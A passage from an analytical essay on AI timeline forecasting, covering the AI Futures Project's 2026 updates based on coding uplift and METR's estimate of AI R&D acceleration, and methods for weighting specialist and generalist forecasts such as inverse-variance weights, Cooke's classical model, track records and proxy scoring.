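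By August the team had lost some faith in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods and gave the most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *u* today, must reach *U*, and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

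*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. The next table changes only the present uplift.

| Source of the estimate | Present uplift | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| METR study, low end | 1.04 | 44 months |
| METR study, high end | 1.2 | 33 months |
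| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 months |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 13 months |

Modest research into how much AI helps programmers now could move the forecast date by two and a half years. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated how much AI helped them.

The doubling time is just as uncertain. In the staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The authors raised this to about 3.5 months because an unusually strong model had come out during that period. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the doubling time was longer. That change alone added about six months to the wait.

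The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The authors extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. That guess is another judgment about how a measurement relates to the outcome they care about.

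All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. It may be a weak reason, because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. In August, their dates moved only slightly earlier overall.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Since August, all their forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. They therefore leave out the chance of such a slowdown, one of the main subjects to which generalists might have something to add.

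The largest change came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

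The team moved its forecasts earlier in response. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI, would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

The team also kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, which implied slower growth since then, the median date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

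Outsiders can't fully check the measurement behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. He thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

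Someone could have learned how fast Anthropic was moving by reading METR's report in an afternoon, but would have needed a model like the project's to turn that into a date. The team had spent years building its model before it learned, from a few numbers in METR's report, that AI research was speeding up much faster than it had expected.

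## How much weight to give hours and track record

Suppose a reader has two dates for TAI, one from someone who has studied the question for years and one from a good general forecaster who spent an afternoon on it. To average them, she has to choose weights. A standard formula gives the best weights for independent forecasts. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into it, but trying different ones shows which unknowns matter most.

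### A formula for the weights

If two forecasts have independent errors that average zero, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the expected squared error. Call the two expected squared errors *V*₁ and *V*₂, and put a weight *w* on the first forecast. The weighted average then has an expected squared error of

*w*²*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*V*₂,

which is smallest when *w* = *V*₂ ÷ (*V*₁ + *V*₂). A forecaster with half the squared error therefore gets twice the weight.

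Let a forecaster's expected squared error be *t* + *s*/*h*, where *h* is her hours of thought, *s* is the variance of her noise after one hour, and *t* is the variance of a bias that hours don't remove. Each person's bias is fixed, but we don't know its size or direction, so we treat it as a random draw with mean zero. As before, we measure errors in the natural logarithm of the number of years to go. Dividing *s* by *h* assumes that each hour produces an independent estimate. This probably overstates the benefit of long study, because the thousandth hour is likely to repeat a lot of earlier thinking.

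The table uses *t* = 0.20 and *s* = 1.

| Hours | Expected squared error | Weight compared with five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.201 | 1.99 |

Someone who has spent 1,000 hours thinking about transformative AI gets only about twice the weight of someone who has spent five. Most of the gain comes in the first twenty hours.

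All of these inputs are assumptions. A *t* of 0.20 means that a typical bias makes the estimated wait wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The mistakes that critics found in Bio Anchors and the *AI 2027* model changed the estimated wait by about 0.6 and 0.7 log-years. The squares of these changes are 0.36 and 0.49, so 0.20 may be too low for a forecast based on one model. If *t* were 0.40 for everyone, 1,000 hours would get only 1.5 times the weight of five hours.

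Hours matter far more if they also reduce the bias. In the next table, the five-hour newcomer's error stays at 0.40 and only the bias remaining after 1,000 hours varies.

| Bias variance after 1,000 hours | Expected squared error | Weight compared with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (study makes it worse) | 0.401 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 (study has no effect on it) | 0.201 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 4.0 |
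| 0.05 | 0.051 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 36 |

Much of the dispute about hours is about which row is right. Anyone who gives specialists ten times the weight of newcomers has to believe that study removes about four-fifths of the variance of the specialists' bias.

### Ten people with the same bias

The formula assumes independent errors, but long-time thinkers share many of their sources. Suppose ten of them have spent 1,000 hours each and have the same bias. Averaging their forecasts removes the little noise they have left, but the squared error stays at 0.20. If ten newcomers have spent five hours each and their biases are independent, their average forecast has a squared error of 0.40 ÷ 10, or 0.04. The newcomers as a group then deserve five times the weight of the long-time thinkers, even though they have spent 50 hours in total rather than 10,000.

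Newcomers can share a bias too. If half the variance of their bias is common to all ten, their average has a squared error of 0.13. If all of it is common, the error is 0.22, slightly worse than the specialists'. The superforecasters in the XPT mostly underestimated AI progress together, so 0.04, which assumes no shared bias, is too optimistic for a group like them. Long-time thinkers disagree with one another by decades, so their biases can't all be the same. Both groups probably fall somewhere between the extremes, and the reader has to guess how much of each group's bias is shared.

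### Equal weights and Cooke's classical model

The simplest policy is to give everyone the same weight, which avoids estimating anyone's error. Unequal weights can raise the combined error more than they lower it. If two forecasters have squared errors of 0.40 and 0.201, equal weights give a combined error of 0.150, and the ideal weights, about two to one in favor of the better forecaster, lower it to 0.134. But if the reader gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse forecaster by mistake, the error rises to 0.200. That loss is three times the gain, so she should be at least 75% sure who is better before she uses weights of two to one.

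In 1988, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to base experts' weights on evidence. In their "classical model", each expert answers the question of interest and some calibration questions, often about ten, from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions or soon will. For each quantity, the expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

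The experts then receive two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance of seeing so many misses if the expert's ranges were right (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). If two of ten true values fall outside someone's 90% ranges, the chance of at least that many misses is 26%, which is no cause for concern. If seven fall outside, the chance is about one in 100,000. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. The organisers multiply the two scores, usually drop experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, and weight the rest by the product.

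Accuracy dominates the product because it varies much more than the information score. For example, an expert with an accuracy of 0.5 and an information score of 1 gets a product of 0.5. A second expert gives narrower ranges and scores 2 on information, but has an accuracy of 0.01, so their product is 0.02. The first expert receives 96% of the weight.

Most experts do badly on the accuracy test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts passed at the usual 5% level. The researchers set performance weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

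They also checked whether the best experts were just lucky. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each study a thousand times, which should make little difference if the experts are equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So experts do differ in accuracy, and ten or so questions can be enough to detect some of the differences.

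The advantage of performance weights is limited, though. They won because they gave narrower ranges, while equal weights had better statistical accuracy on the test questions (0.54 against 0.43). Part of the gain in prediction also came from combining experts' whole distributions rather than just their medians. Compared with an equal average of the medians, combining whole distributions improved predictions by 58% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights, which don't require anyone to decide which experts to trust.

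The weights can also be very unstable. In a study of rising sea levels with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the set. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations with eight experts and 20 questions, where choosing the best cutoff put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and brought little or no gain on new questions. Without a cutoff, performance weights reduced errors by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights.

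Ten questions may be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Hanea, McBride and colleagues say in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers still disagree about the merits of performance weights.

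*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early test of the method, in which Cooke and Goossens gave technical questions to teachers at a training institution and to their students. The teachers had significantly better calibration and information scores. This is some evidence that experience helps in subjects where people can find out whether they are right.

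For TAI, organisers could use calibration questions about benchmark scores, data centres and AI companies' revenue. The sea-level study has already used questions with known answers to weight forecasts of the distant future. But researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions they care about, so the 42 wins out of 49 are all on calibration questions. We would have to assume that people who judge next year's revenue well also judge TAI well.

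### Weights that change as a record grows

Tournament organisers usually have more evidence about forecasters than their answers to ten questions. In the Good Judgment Project, prediction markets were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts, but *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that teams' forecasts beat the markets once researchers weighted and adjusted them. The researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts, to people with good records and to people who updated often, and adjusted the result for consistent over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage over the markets was largest at the start of long questions.

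A new tournament has no track records to use. In a 2021 analysis of a later IARPA tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues studied how quickly records become useful. Before forecasting began, volunteers spent about 50 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers predicted each volunteer's accuracy on later questions from the test results and personal details such as education, then added the volunteer's forecasting record as questions closed.

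The tests and personal details accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between the 326 volunteers. Once 20 questions had closed, past performance was already the better predictor, and by 80 questions the full model explained 57% of the differences. Past performance included how active someone had been, and until 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts they had made was a better guide than the accuracy of those forecasts. In a second season, which used paid online workers who all had to make at least five forecasts per session, accuracy was the better guide from the start.

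Weighting forecasters by predicted skill improved the crowd's forecasts, but only by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations in the first season. Sophisticated measures of skill added little to simple ones. A reader choosing whom to trust on AI could likewise rely on signs of good reasoning at first and shift to the person's record after a few dozen results. That shift should probably come later than the volunteers' figures suggest, because one new model can settle many AI questions at once.

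### Scoring people by their distance from the crowd

Distance from the crowd's forecasts predicted accuracy well in the political tournament, and it can serve as a score when no answers are available. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a stand-in such as the crowd's forecast. If a forecaster says *q* and the crowd's forecast is *c*, her score is (*q* − *c*)², which is available immediately. In the Good Judgment Project's data, this worked about as well as scores based on actual outcomes when there were few questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when researchers compared pairs of forecasters using 30 questions, the one closer to the crowd was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

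The method needs a crowd with no consistent bias. Let *p* be the real chance of the event and *q* a forecaster's estimate of it. If the crowd's forecast is *p* plus random noise that averages zero and is independent of *q*, the forecaster's expected score is (*q* − *p*)² plus the variance of the noise. The noise adds the same amount to everyone's expected score, so the ranking is right. But if the crowd is consistently off by *b*, the expected score is best when *q* equals *p* + *b*, which rewards people for sharing the crowd's mistake.

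Suppose the real chance of TAI by 2040 is 60%, and the crowd says 30%. A forecaster who says 55% gets a proxy score of 0.0625, while one who says 32% gets 0.0004, where lower is better. Measured against the real chance, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0784, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Something like this could have happened with the XPT's benchmark questions, where scoring the AI experts by their distance from the superforecasters would have penalised them for expecting faster progress, although the experts turned out to be closer to the truth.

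Atanasov and Himmelstein describe two possible remedies. One is to model the crowd's bias and correct for it, but for TAI that bias is itself in dispute. The other is to measure how much worse the crowd's forecast becomes without a particular person. They imagine twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom give the same number while one gives a very different number. The nineteen may all be using the same information, so the twentieth could be the most valuable member. This measure would suit a field where many people rely on the same few reports, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

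### How Epoch AI weighted timelines

In January 2023 Epoch AI published a review of AI timelines in which eight of its staff weighted five judgment-based forecasts. They estimated how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem, and averaged their estimates.

| Source | Median date | Average weight | Range across staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
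| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

The two groups with forecasting records received 63% of the weight, and the two individuals who had written at length about timelines received 29%. Epoch AI says most of its staff knew and trusted the forecasting ability of Samotsvety and Metaculus. The staff disagreed most about Cotra. Those who gave her personal forecast more weight also tended to favour her Bio Anchors model, so the weights they gave people may partly reflect their opinions of the arguments.

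The weights made very little difference to the result. Epoch AI combined the forecasts by averaging the logarithms of their odds, which gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2050 and a median of 2045. Equal weights would have given about 53% by 2050. No set of weights could have moved the combined median earlier than 2039, so if TAI arrives around 2030, the median of every forecast on the list will have been too late.

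The staff also weighted five explicit models, and the choice of weights mattered much more there. Bio Anchors gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which mostly ignore the details of AI and are based on how often ambitious research projects of this kind succeed, gave 11%. One member of staff put 83% of the weight on Bio Anchors, and another put 14%. Averaging the models' probabilities with these two people's weights gives about 41% and 16%.

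The five sources were also less independent than they appear. A reader commenting on the forum version of the *literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* wished it were easier to tell how independent they were, and assumed that Metaculus already took the others into account. Epoch asked Samotsvety for an updated forecast, and the team met on 21 January to discuss it (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*). The new dates were much earlier than those from a few months before, largely because the team had started to rely more on detailed models of AI progress. The team with the best forecasting record had moved towards the specialists' approach, so its agreement with Cotra was weaker confirmation than it looked.

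### When to defer to someone

Some people doubt that forecasting records from other fields deserve any weight. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argued in a forum discussion that superforecasters' views on AI should be "basically no update". He gave four reasons to defer to someone:

- They have a visibly good record in exactly the field in question.
- Their profession strongly selects for being right, as mathematics does, because others can check the work.
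- They keep making correct arguments that change your mind.
- They are much smarter than you and probably honest.

Larsen thinks superforecasters fail all four. They have badly underestimated benchmark scores, and tournaments select for accuracy much less strongly than mathematics does. The superforecasters he has met were smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI. He sees no more reason to defer to them for their general ability than to defer to someone with a perfect score on a college entrance exam. He also thinks groups reason better when members work things out for themselves, because deference spreads mistakes and leaves fewer people producing new ideas.

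Larsen's list does not include hours of thought, and it gives less support to long-time thinkers than one might expect. The first two reasons on it apply to no one yet, because there is no outcome to check. The third depends on the reader's ability to judge arguments about AI, an ability she lacked when she decided to defer.

A commenter replied that superforecasters should be the starting point. The commenter saw their poor results on AI as a reason to move towards people who have done better, including Larsen and his colleagues, but questioned how far. Success in forecasting benchmarks might have little to do with claims about AI risk, though the commenter found success in forecasting revenue more relevant. Larsen accepted that he was using his own views on AI to dismiss superforecasters, but thought it reasonable to judge people partly by their arguments. He saw the main disagreement as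 whether AI is more like an ordinary technology or a new species.

Suppose a reader puts 70% on the XPT's superforecasters having the better view of TAI and 30% on its AI experts. The experts gave the benchmark and Olympiad results roughly three times the probability that the superforecasters did, if we count the results as one event. That raises the reader's probability that the experts have the better view from 30% to 56%. If she thinks there is an even chance that skill at forecasting benchmarks is irrelevant to TAI, she should end up halfway between, at 43%. Counting the four results as independent would have given 97% before that adjustment.

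The label "superforecaster" may also be less informative than either side assumes. Another participant in the discussion guessed that 30 to 60% of people who work full-time on AI safety could earn it if they put in the time, since few people ever make the hundred or so forecasts it requires. This commenter placed questions on a spectrum from geopolitics, where generalists do well, to choosing a chess move, which requires a chess expert, and was very unsure where long-term AI forecasts belong on it.

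### Combining two medians

Suppose that at the start of 2027, a specialist with 1,000 hours gives a median wait of 4 years for TAI, and a generalist with 5 hours gives 20 years. Because we measure errors in log-years, we average the logarithms of the two waits. With equal weights, the combined wait is √(4 × 20), or about 8.9 years. The table shows the effect of different assumptions, starting from *t* = 0.20 and *s* = 1.

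| Assumption | Weight on the specialist | Combined wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 8.9 years | Late 2035 |
| Hours reduce only noise | 67% | 6.9 years | Late 2033 |
| Hours also halve the variance of the specialist's bias | 80% | 5.5 years | Mid-2032 |
| Hours reduce only noise, but the generalist's good record means half the usual bias variance | 60% | 7.6 years | Mid-2034 |
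| Each speaks for ten people; only the specialists share a bias | 17% | 15.3 years | Early 2042 |
| Both have much larger biases (*t* = 1) | 55% | 8.3 years | Early 2035 |

Whether the specialists share a bias makes the biggest difference, and a reader who compared only hours could easily overlook it. The scale also matters. With 67% of the weight on the specialist, averaging calendar years instead of logarithms would give early 2036 rather than late 2033.

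The last row may be the most realistic. If *t* were really 0.20, two independent forecasts would differ by a factor of five or more only about 4% of the time. When sensible people disagree this much, either they mean different things by TAI or at least one of them has a large bias. If we can't tell who is biased, the weights should move back towards equal.

A single combined date also hides the disagreement. For most decisions, combining the two people's probabilities of TAI by a particular year is better. If the specialist gives a 70% chance of TAI by 2035 and the generalist gives 15%, giving the specialist twice the weight produces about 52%. That figure averages two very different views of the world, and new evidence could soon favour one of them.

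### What to ask about someone's hours

In the formula, increasing a specialist's thinking time from 100 hours to 1,000 only reduces her squared error from 0.210 to 0.201. The size of her bias matters much more. A reader who hears that someone has thought about TAI for years should therefore ask about things that could have reduced that person's bias.

It helps to know how a specialist spent her hours. Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the largest source of error in her model's inputs. A specialist should be able to name the two or three inputs that most affect her forecast date for TAI and say how long she spent on each. If she spent most of her time on the details of a scenario, or on arguments about what happens after TAI arrives, those hours did little to improve her estimate of that date.

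A forecaster should also be able to say what feedback she has had. Twenty forecasts of AI companies' revenue that she has checked against the results count for more than a hundred conversations with people who agree with her.

Written forecasts with dates make a track record much easier to check, because people misremember what they predicted. A reader can look at how often a forecaster changed her numbers and why. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent, small updates were associated with accuracy in political forecasting. Someone who has given the same date for ten years may not be paying attention, and someone who changes her date only when her friends change theirs adds little to what they have already said.

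Finally, the weight a forecast gets should depend on who has checked the model behind it. Sarma and colleagues say that the most influential models in AGI forecasting lack independent validation. They recommend that outsiders challenge a model's main assumptions, test how much the answer depends on each one, and compare the model's predictions with what happens. They also recommend that these outsiders be independent of the organisations whose futures they are forecasting. A specialist has a better claim to extra weight if she has published her model, paid critics to look for mistakes and changed her date when they found some than if she has only spent longer thinking.
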